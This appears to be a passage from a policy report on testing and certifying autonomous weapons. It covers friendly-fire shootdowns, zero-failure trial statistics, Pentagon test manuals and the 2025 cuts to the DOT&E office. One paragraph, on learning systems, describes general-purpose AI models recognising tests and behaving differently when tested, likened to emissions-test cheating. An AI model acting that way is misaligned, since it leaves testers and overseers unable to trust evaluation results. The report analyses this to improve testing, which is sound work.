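In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The *Gettysburg* had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

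The navy published its inquiry a year later. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

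Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more emphasis on the lack of joint training. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of its group.

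The *Gettysburg* had passed at least one live test. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes a statement that the ship had launched a missile and intercepted a target using its updated combat software. The test showed that the ship could hit what it aimed at, but not whether the crew would recognise a friendly jet at night with half their information missing.

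Afterwards the navy found that the identification software had problems on Aegis ships across the fleet. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. It also relieved the captain and started 15 training initiatives.

The shootdowns of 2003 and 2024 both involved automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust an automated system too much. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake by acting against correct data. Telling crews to trust their machines either more or less would therefore prevent one kind of accident but make the other more likely. Showing them when the machine is failing would help more. Testers can check whether a system does this only if they test the crew, the software and the data links together and deliberately make parts of the system fail.

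### Autonomous boats in trials

The most recent failures happened in trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials worked on a software fault, a second autonomous boat hit the stalled one, rode over its deck and fell back into the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

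These accidents are weak evidence that the boats will fail in war, because trials are meant to find faults. But they suggest that autonomy won't end failures in how people and machines work together. Nobody was steering the boats, but people still had to tow them, restart them and connect software from different companies.

### Which faults a test could have caught

| Failure | Kind of fault | What would have exposed it | Who knew beforehand |
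|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 exploders and depth | Ordinary test could catch it | Live shots at real targets | Captains, well before the navy fixed it |
| Patriot, Dhahran | Appears only in untested conditions | A continuous run of 20 hours or more | The army, two weeks earlier |
| *Vincennes* | Human-machine teamwork | Surprise trials that included harmless aircraft | An engineer who wanted a clearer display |
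| Patriot identification, 2003 | Ordinary test could catch it | Exercises, which did expose it | Operators, pilots and testers |
| Patriot false tracks, 2003 | Appears only in untested conditions | Several batteries working close together | Apparently nobody |
| *Gettysburg* | Human-machine teamwork, with faulty equipment | Longer joint training with equipment failing | Crew members, who did not properly report it upwards |

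The sorting is rough, because most of these accidents had several causes. The *Gettysburg*'s identification faults, for example, were both a software problem and a failure of teamwork. Still, judging by the last column, better tests alone would probably not have been enough. Only the false tracks seem to have surprised everyone. In the other cases, someone had seen at least part of the danger but either could not persuade the people in charge or did not tell them in time.

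Leaders sometimes went ahead with weapons knowing that testing was incomplete. An early GAO review warned that the armed forces would deploy the Aegis cruiser and the Patriot before fully demonstrating them in representative combat conditions, partly because testers lacked realistic jammers and target aircraft. *Machine Failing* cites another GAO finding, from the 1980s, that the army thought it had to start producing Patriots even though tests had identified major problems.

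### How far self-interest goes

These cases only partly support the claim that militaries have their own reasons to demand reliability. Submarine captains risked their careers to get a better torpedo, and pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot missile batteries. But the people with the strongest reason to want a fault fixed could rarely fix it themselves, and those who could also had schedules, budgets and reputations to protect.

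It is less clear whether armed forces try harder to fix faults that endanger their own side. After the *Gettysburg* shot down a US jet, the navy dismissed the captain and paid for repairs across the fleet. After the *Vincennes* killed 290 civilians, it changed the displays and punished nobody. This contrast suggests that they may, but the two cases are 36 years apart and differ in many other ways. The Patriot's identification fault also endangered friendly pilots, yet the army left it unfixed through years of exercises. The fastest repair was for the fault at Dhahran, which let enemy missiles through. However, the Mark 14's faults let enemy ships escape, and the navy did not fix the last fault until September 1943.

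This set of cases is also biased, since it contains only weapons that failed in war or in public. When a bad test result stops a weapon, as happened with the army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, there is no accident to investigate. The record of failures therefore can't show how often self-interest leads militaries to stop unreliable weapons before they cause an accident.

These failures show that self-interest is a poor substitute for outside enforcement. In the worst delays, the office responsible for the weapon also judged whether it worked, and users who complained had no power to stop it. A test requirement that left the decision with the same office would probably have changed little. An effective requirement would have needed a tester who could insist on live firings, long runs and crews given no warning, and whose findings a programme manager could not ignore.

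## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A tester who can require live firings still has to decide how many are enough. The number rises quickly as the failure that the limit has to rule out becomes rarer.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest calculation applies when a weapon passes every trial. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a well-established way to certify, with a stated confidence, that a system meets a stated reliability.

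Suppose a drone picks the right object with probability R on each trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is Rⁿ. A drone that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row and just under a 5% chance of passing 299. Passing 100 trials is therefore poor evidence that a drone is more than 99% reliable. If a drone passes 299, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable, because a less reliable drone would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

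In general, testers who want to claim reliability R with confidence C need enough trials that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. They take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability claimed | Clean trials for 90% confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
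| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

Each extra nine in a reliability claim, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the required trials by about ten. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Some engineers use fewer trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* cites an argument that 14 runs may suffice for 90% reliability with 90% confidence. On their own, 14 runs without a failure give only 77% confidence, so a plan that short has to rely on other evidence about the system.

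The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular drone is reliable enough. Suppose a manufacturer's drone is exactly 99% reliable and fails the 299-trial test. The manufacturer makes a change that doesn't improve reliability, then tries again. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. A test requirement that allows repeat attempts should count the failed ones or make each new test stricter.

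The rule can also reject good weapons. A drone that is 99.9% reliable fails a tenth as often as the claim allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Drafters could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence in 99% reliability. This drone would then pass 92% of the time, but the army would have to pay for 174 more trials.

More cautious methods require more additional testing after a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that one additional failure greatly increases the number of runs needed. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the example of a safety monitor for a self-driving car. A hypothetical assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target,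 then draws the most pessimistic conclusion that the evidence allows. Under one set of assumptions, a single failure permanently destroys the assessor's confidence, because a monitor that met the target might almost never make that kind of error. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, a finite number of further clean trials is enough to restore that confidence.

The zero-failure rule assumes that the trials are independent, the software stays the same, and the test conditions match those of actual use.

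Trials that tend to succeed or fail together support a weaker reliability claim than the same number of independent trials. Suppose an army flies a drone 100 times a day for 30 days without a failure. If the flights are independent, those 3,000 trials are enough to claim 99.9% reliability. But if each day's light and weather determine whether the drone works, all 100 flights on a given day will succeed or fail together. The army then has only 30 independent trials, which support a claim of about 90%.

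Matching the conditions of use can also multiply the number of trials needed. A requirement for 99% reliability on average, over a realistic mixture of conditions, takes 299 trials. Requiring 99% in each combination of day or night, desert, forest or town, and jamming or no jamming takes 3,588 trials, because there are 12 combinations. However, a drone could meet the average requirement while doing badly in towns at night, where its mistakes would probably kill the most civilians.

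### When most objects are not targets

Even a correct reliability figure can mislead if valid targets are rare. Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are valid targets. It detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
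| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of the flagged vehicles are not targets. Yet the drone classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise "99% accuracy". A broken drone that never flagged anything would score 99.5%, because only 0.5% of the vehicles are targets.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines measures that distinguish these results. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 99%. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 32%. For people living near the fighting, precision and the total number of false flags matter far more than accuracy.

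Raising precision to 90% without missing more targets would mean wrongly flagging only about one in 1,900 non-target vehicles. To show this with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 5,650 non-target vehicles in a row without a false flag.

Precision also depends on the mix of objects on the test range. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were targets, the same drone would flag 4,750 targets and 50 other vehicles, for a precision of 99%. Testers who stock a range mostly with tanks will therefore measure a higher precision than the drone would have where targets are rare. In 2003, the Patriots faced thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

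A contract also has to reward the right balance of errors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical detector for chemical attacks. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, training will increase false alarms, possibly until the detector is useless. Records also need to give the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

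Analysts also have to establish the right answer for each trial. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and doesn't crash, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. In war, they would often have to judge a drone's choice from wreckage, or from the same video that may have caused the drone to err. On a test range, they at least know what each vehicle was.

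### How learning systems break the assumptions

Engineers know roughly where an aircraft's performance will change sharply, for example near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns in its February guidebook that nobody has a comparable theory for most machine learning, in which software learns a procedure from examples. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, and the inputs where this happens can be scattered across the ordinary range of conditions. A drone that recognises a truck from one kilometre and from two may fail to recognise it from one and a half. Passing 2,995 trials over green summer fields is very little evidence of how a drone will behave in snow.

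An enemy makes this worse, because the rule applies only when the conditions are random, and an enemy can choose them. Imagine that one camouflage pattern in 10,000 makes a drone mistake a tank for a bus. If testers try 2,995 patterns at random, they have about a 74% chance of missing the bad one and reporting that the drone is at least 99.9% reliable. An enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every tank, and the drone's reliability against that army will fall to almost zero.

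The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so strictly speaking, every update creates a new product and the count of trials restarts at zero. An army that updated its drones weekly and wanted to show 99.9% reliability each time would have to run 428 trials a day.

Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the old evidence is wasteful. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that let an assessor reuse that evidence if they can justify believing that the new version is an improvement. This belief is easier to justify for a corrected line of code than for a retrained neural network, because retraining may change how the network responds to objects unrelated to the fault.

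Some systems change without any update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps using tools and memory, weaken all eight. In one of their scenarios, a system tracks ships across successive naval watches and passes on its own earlier inferences mixed with real observations. What it remembers affects what it does, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping its memory would restore the system that testers examined but remove the ability to track ships across watches, which the navy wanted.

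Richard and colleagues study command software, which may not fire weapons itself, but a weapon built on similar agents would have the same problems. An agent's errors can also build up because each output becomes the next input. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time, even if the errors are independent. Testing each step separately would therefore overstate the agent's reliability.

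Drones that share software can all fail at once, so testers who fly 1,000 of them on one clear morning learn little more about a shared fault than they would from flying one. But shared software also lets developers fix a fault in every drone once testers find it in one.

General-purpose AI models are also harder to test because they can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Simpler software can be programmed to do this, as when Volkswagen made diesel cars detect laboratory emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. A model can recognise a test without such programming, because artificial test scenarios often contain clues that real situations lack. If a model recognises four out of five trials in a series of 2,995, only the other 599 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. That is enough to support a claim of 99.5% reliability instead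 of 99.9%. The testers would not know which 599 those were, and adding more trials of the same recognisable kind would not help. Making the trials more realistic and covertly monitoring the model after deployment would help more, though monitoring would mean discovering some failures in the field.

### Ways to manage with fewer trials

A simulator can run 29,956 flights without using any fuel, and can include situations too dangerous to stage. But the results apply to the simulated world, and if its fog is easier to see through than real fog, more runs will only make testers more confident in a wrong answer. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several projects that combine simulation with other methods. In one project, on a robot for grasping space debris, transferring results from simulation to hardware was still an open problem. The defence project had only preliminary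 evidence from set scenarios, and its developers still lacked guarantees for key behaviour in the field. Simulation is probably best used to look for likely failures, so that testers can decide which live trials to run.

Designed experiments get more information from each live trial by varying several conditions at once. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and jammed or clear, make 1,024 combinations, but as few as six well-chosen trials can include every pairing of settings for any two conditions. This is a good way to find faults that two conditions cause together, though six trials can't prove a low failure rate. Statisticians can also fit a model to the results to estimate performance in untested combinations.

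Those estimates assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense cautions that the usual methods therefore tend to overestimate how predictable learning systems are and miss their worst behaviour. It recommends adding adversarial tests, in which testers or software deliberately search for failures and use each result to choose the next attempt. This search is much better at finding the bad camouflage pattern, but it can't give a failure rate because the trials aren't chosen at random. If a team finds 12 ways to fool a drone in a month, it can't put 12 into the formula. A requirement probably needs the usual tests to estimate ordinary performance and adversarial tests to look for disasters.

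Another approach is to limit where and when the weapon may operate. A drone that may attack only warships, by day, in waters closed to civilian traffic needs testing in far fewer conditions. The limit also improves the base rate, since most of the ships the drone detects there will be valid targets. This seems the most promising remedy because it narrows the claim to fit the evidence. Richard and colleagues likewise conclude that testers can support narrow claims about a bounded mission, once the methods mature, but not broad claims about a whole system. However, the limit makes the weapon less useful militarily, and somebody has to enforce it, since crews may exceed limits, as the one at Dhahran did when it ran its Patriot battery for far longer than the designers had intended.

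A run-time monitor checks a weapon's behavior while it operates. In the version the Department of Defense describes, a decision module checks whether the learned model is in a familiar situation and producing a plausible output. If not, the module switches control to a simpler system that is less capable but more dependable. A monitor can also use the model's stated confidence, provided that confidence matches how often the model is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this match as part of reliability, on the grounds that a system should fail predictably as well as rarely. A drone that is wrong 5% of the time but reports low confidence in those cases can hold its fire, which makes it safer than one that is wrong 2% of the time and always reports high confidence.

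Testing the monitor and the model separately saves almost no flights if testers rely on natural errors, because they can test the monitor only when the model makes an error. Suppose the model errs once in 100 flights and the monitor misses one error in 100, so that one flight in 10,000 ends in an uncaught error. Testing the whole system to show this would take 29,956 flights. Testing each part separately would take only 299 trials per part, but each trial of the monitor needs an error, and at one error per 100 flights, collecting 299 would take about 29,900 flights. Testers can provoke errors artificially, but those may be easier to catch than natural ones. The department adds that testers must also check that the switch to the backup happens in time, that the backup can do the job, and that the parts do not interfere with each other.

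After an update, testers can rerun a fixed set of earlier trials to check that nothing has got worse. This is called regression testing, and Directive 3000.09 requires it for changes to autonomous weapons. It takes little work if a computer can run the trials. But developers who see the same trials after every update will learn to pass them, deliberately or not, so some trials have to stay secret and change over time. Richard and colleagues also propose giving test evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for it. For example, a drone's approval might lapse after six months, or as soon as it receives a new camera, even if nobody has reported a problem. Anyone who wants to keep using the weapon then has to justify doing so, and a failure to review it is less likely to be mistaken for approval.

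### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires several of these remedies. Testers must keep back a set of data that developers never see. This set must contain no examples from the training data, represent real operations and include unfamiliar cases. Test plans must cover accuracy, precision and recall, and identify situations that might push the system outside its expected limits. Other tests cover deliberate deception, corrupted training data, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

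The duties continue after the weapon enters service. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system and criteria for when to test it again. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift, where inputs no longer resemble those the system learned from, and must support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. The manual also requires programmes to show that they follow the department's ethical principles for AI, so its technical and ethical language are less separate than the argument for test requirements implies.

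Manual 5000.101 does not specify a numerical pass mark, how many trials a programme must run or how confident testers must be. It refers to the performance that officials set for each system when they write its requirements. The February guidebook likewise bases minimum performance on each mission's goals. There are reasons to set standards separately, since a decoy drone and a missile that attacks ships near a port should not have the same permitted error rate. Other US weapons, including nuclear weapons, do have numerical limits. But without a common figure, outsiders may not notice when an official lowers the standard for one weapon.

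The manual also leaves out some of the systems that are hardest to test. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. The Pentagon has already begun to adopt those technologies. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues note that the announcement included a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Agent Network is not itself a weapon, but the manual would also exclude a weapon that ran on a generative model.

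Much of the Pentagon's AI-specific advice is in guidebooks, which have less force than manuals. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish the instructions and manuals that state what the Pentagon requires from the guidebooks that supplement them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through the purchase of an imagined AI targeting system and finds that the main instructions require a test strategy, while supplementary guidance supplies the AI-specific measures. Officials who wanted easier tests could ignore or withdraw that guidance without changing the binding instructions.

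The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which followed in September 2025, lists difficulties including requirements that are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and opaque software whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. It also says that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards designers, developers and testers. It proposes several methods, including task-based certification, which would approve a system for particular tasks. Supporting a claim about one task in stated conditions takes far fewer trials than supporting a claim that the system is reliable in general.

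### Grading software by how much it controls

Military safety engineers faced a version of this problem before modern AI. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers assess ordinary hazards by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The lowest probability level, short of removing the hazard, is generally less than one in a million. Showing that by the zero-failure rule would take almost three million trials without a failure.

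For software, the standard largely gives up on estimating probability. It explains that the chance of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine, and that engineers can't estimate it as they do for hardware. A pump wears out in much the same way as thousands of earlier pumps, but each piece of software is different. Engineers instead grade software by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has. The more it controls, the more closely they must examine it. For accidents that could kill, the grades are:

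| Software category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without analysis of code |
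| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

The standard is still in use. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a slightly dated revision as the current version, and the Air Force (2026) applied the standard's software categories, under different labels, in a supplement for one of its test centres.

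This approach suits a limit on autonomous weapons because it doesn't require a failure rate that testers can't measure, and it demands the most work where people have the least chance to intervene. But it measures effort, so a team can complete every task and still produce an unsafe weapon. The hardest task, analysing the code, also reveals less about a learned model than about conventional software, because a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no clear meaning to engineers.

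The grades give manufacturers a reason to argue that a human is in control. If a drone's software needs an operator to approve each strike, its maker might claim the redundant category and avoid the code analysis. The standard makes this harder by requiring independent safeguards that can respond in time. An operator who has three seconds to decide and sees only the drone's own picture would hardly qualify, but the requirement works only if someone is willing to reject the maker's claim.

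Skipping tasks for the most critical software does not automatically stop a weapon programme, but engineers must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting the risk. Before the system can expose people to that risk, a representative of its users must formally agree, and then an authorised official must accept the risk.

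## US operational test law and the office that enforces it

The people who run a weapon programme usually want the weapon to enter service. US law therefore requires the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who is outside the programme, to give an opinion on major weapons. These laws are about 40 years old, so they are some of the best American evidence on how well a test rule lasts.

### How test duties became law

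In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outsiders the Nixon administration had asked to review the Pentagon, concluded that operational testing was inadequate and recommended an independent agency to oversee it. The armed services built up their own operational test organisations over the next few years, but the Pentagon left oversight of testing with its research and engineering office, which also supervised weapons development.

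Congress created DOT&E as an independent office in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, attributes the decision to years of failures, including M16 rifles that jammed in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). That margin fits the idea that people who disagree about the military can still agree that its weapons should work.

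The Sergeant York was a tank chassis with a radar and two 40-millimetre guns, meant to protect armoured units from aircraft and helicopters. The army began buying it before realistic tests were complete. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, because the tests showed too little improvement over existing weapons to justify the cost. This is one of the clearest cases of a leader accepting bad test results for a weapon that a service wanted, but the law did not require Weinberger to cancel it.

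The army and James Burton, an Air Force colonel, disagreed over how realistically to test the army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Bradley carries soldiers alongside fuel, shells and anti-tank missiles, which can burn or explode when the vehicle is hit. Burton wanted the army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley loaded as it would be in combat. According to POGO, the army resisted for years, and no law explicitly required tests with live rounds. Army officials allegedly misled Congress about the vehicle's performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

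Congress passed the live-fire law in October 1986. It requires the military to shoot at combat-loaded vehicles, and to fire new munitions and missiles at suitable targets, before full production. It also barred major programmes from full production until they had completed an initial operational test. Congress moved that rule into its own section in 1989, and in 1994 it assigned the Director to monitor live-fire tests.

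### What the Director can block

Three sections of federal law now govern operational testing. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Section 139) sets up the office. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them, but must tell Congress why. The Director may see any Pentagon record the job requires, send observers to any operational test and take concerns straight to the secretary of defence. The Director can only advise on developmental testing, so the independent check applies mainly to the later stages of a programme.

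Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* covers operational testing, and section 4172 covers live-fire testing. Together they give the Director more power before a test than after it:

| Stage | What the law requires | Can the Director stop the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The Director's written approval of the plan and its funding | Yes, because the test can't start without it |
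| Number of weapons to test | The Director's decision, for major programmes | Only by delaying the test |
| Full production | A completed operational test, and delivery of the Director's report to Congress | Not if the report is merely unfavourable |
| Use or purchase before the full-production decision | The Director's report "as soon as practicable" afterwards | No |
| Live-fire testing | A completed test and a report from the secretary | No |

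The Director's power to reject a test plan is the closest thing the office has to a veto. If the army proposes to test a drone only in clear weather, against an enemy that never jams its radio, the Director can refuse to approve the plan. The army then can't run the operational test, and without the test it can't begin full production. It also can't meet the test requirement with computer simulation alone. The manufacturer's staff may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

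After the test, the Director reports whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same text as the secretary, who may attach comments but can't edit the findings. The secretary may still approve full production even if the findings are unfavorable.

Section 4171 contains no waiver for the operational test itself, but the law on live-fire tests lets the secretary waive them after certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The secretary must also explain how else the Pentagon will evaluate the weapon. The secretary normally has to do both before formal development starts, which makes it harder to use a waiver to avoid a test that looks likely to go badly. In time of war or mobilisation, the president may suspend any part of the live-fire law.

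The operational test rule controls the move to full production but doesn't stop anyone from using an untested weapon in war, so it has less need of a wartime exception. This probably helps explain why the rule has lasted, since a leader who urgently needs a weapon can send the first batch to the front without asking Congress to change the law.

The rule also leaves out many weapons because it applies only to programmes large enough to count as major and to parts of the missile defence system. A cheap attack drone may fall below the threshold even if the army buys thousands. Survivability tests under the live-fire law cover vehicles and weapons with features that protect their users, so a drone with nobody aboard would usually be exempt unless the secretary chose to include it. Lethality tests could apply to a drone that counts as a missile or a major munition, but they don't measure whether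 it selects a suitable target, which is the main worry about autonomous weapons. They measure only whether it destroys such a target.

### Nearly 1,000 aircraft before full production

The F-35 fighter shows how much a service can buy before the duty to report has any effect. The first, low-rate batch is often about 10% of the planned total, according to POGO. Lockheed Martin began low-rate production of the F-35 in 2007, and the Marine Corps first used the aircraft in an air strike in September 2018, over two months before formal operational testing began. That testing lasted until September 2023, largely because a required simulator was years late. When the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of more than 3,000 planned aircraft to the United States and its allies.

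None of this broke the rule, because production was legally still "low-rate". In 2012, Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, called the early start "acquisition malpractice". By 2024, many squadrons already flew the plane, so a bad report could hardly have stopped it. POGO notes that the Pentagon went ahead despite the serious deficiencies described in the Director's reports.

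Congress still learned from the reports which faults remained, and the Pentagon could fix some of them in aircraft it already owned. But an army buying small drones might have even less reason to wait for testing to finish. A factory could build every drone the army wanted in its first batch, and the model might become obsolete in less time than the F-35 spent in operational testing.

### The order of May 2025

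On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 15 military staff and 30 civilian posts, including no more than one senior executive. Hegseth put the existing senior executives on leave immediately and gave officials seven days to end contractor support and send layoff notices.

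The order said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a former senior defence official complained that Hegseth had not explained who conducted the review, why the office needed exactly 30 people, or where the savings estimate came from. In August 2026 Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the analysis.

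Estimates of the staff cut range from about half to about three quarters, depending on what people count:

| What the figure counts | Before the order | Order's limit | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilians, according to a defence official | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military staff, according to the same official | 94 | 45 | 52% |

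The official told DefenseScoop the figure was 94 people, including 12 military staff. GAO's figure of 126 includes empty posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of those posts were filled, which is still 24 more than the official's 82 civilians. The official may have left out civilians on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth's order sent back to their employers, but that is a guess.

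All these figures omit contractors, so they understate how much expertise the office lost. The office relied on 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Many worked for non-profit research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also managed the office's test data.

### What GAO found a year later

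GAO audited the changes in the first half of 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) concluded that they had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times (2026) points out that GAO did not identify a case where this had already happened.

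The office has regained some staff, with 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025 but far below the earlier 126. According to GAO figures, the cyber team had nine of its ten earlier posts, but the land warfare team had only five of 19 and the air warfare team six of 14. Military Times reported that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. This may matter for autonomous weapons, because DOT&E is responsible for the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI.

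Other losses made the remaining staff less effective. They could not reach the central store of test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work on the contract to manage it. They also had less of the secure office space used for classified programmes. The office lost its senior executive deputies, whose rank had put them on roughly equal terms with two-star generals. Rank can affect whether anyone listens to a tester who finds a serious fault, because the tester may have to argue with a general who wants the weapon. The office gave the deputies' duties to lower-ranking staff, who also kept their existing jobs.

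The list of programmes that the office oversees shrank too. It had contained between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the 92 missing programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, but the office removed some because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost four.

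POGO, which counts only programmes listed for operational testing, found that they fell from 251 to 152. The office dropped the XM7, the army's new rifle, from that list but kept it on the list for live-fire tests. The office's latest report had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the army's planned replacement for some Black Hawk helicopters, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*.

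Section 4171 still applies to a major weapon dropped from the list, so the weapon can't enter full production without an operational test and the Director's report. Removal affects smaller programmes more, many of which received independent oversight only because the Director put them on the list.

### Fast-track programmes

A service can also avoid the rule by using the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route that lets it build a prototype, or field a fairly mature product, within about five years and without the usual milestones. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

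The office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so. There are good reasons to use the route, since a five-year programme may produce something useful before the technology is out of date. The services can also test these weapons themselves, but the route still gives them an easy way to avoid an independent test.

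Section 139 gives the Director a partial remedy by allowing the Director to designate a programme as major, which would bring in the rules on approving test plans and reporting results. The Director has to be willing to use this power and needs enough staff to follow it up. Designation might also achieve little if a service kept using its prototypes and never asked for full production. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of fast-track programmes, so that oversight would no longer depend on the Director's choice.

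This gap matters especially for autonomous weapons, because their software changes quickly and armies want them soon. Even if the wording of a test law stayed the same, more new weapons could go through a route that it barely covers.

### The 2027 budget request

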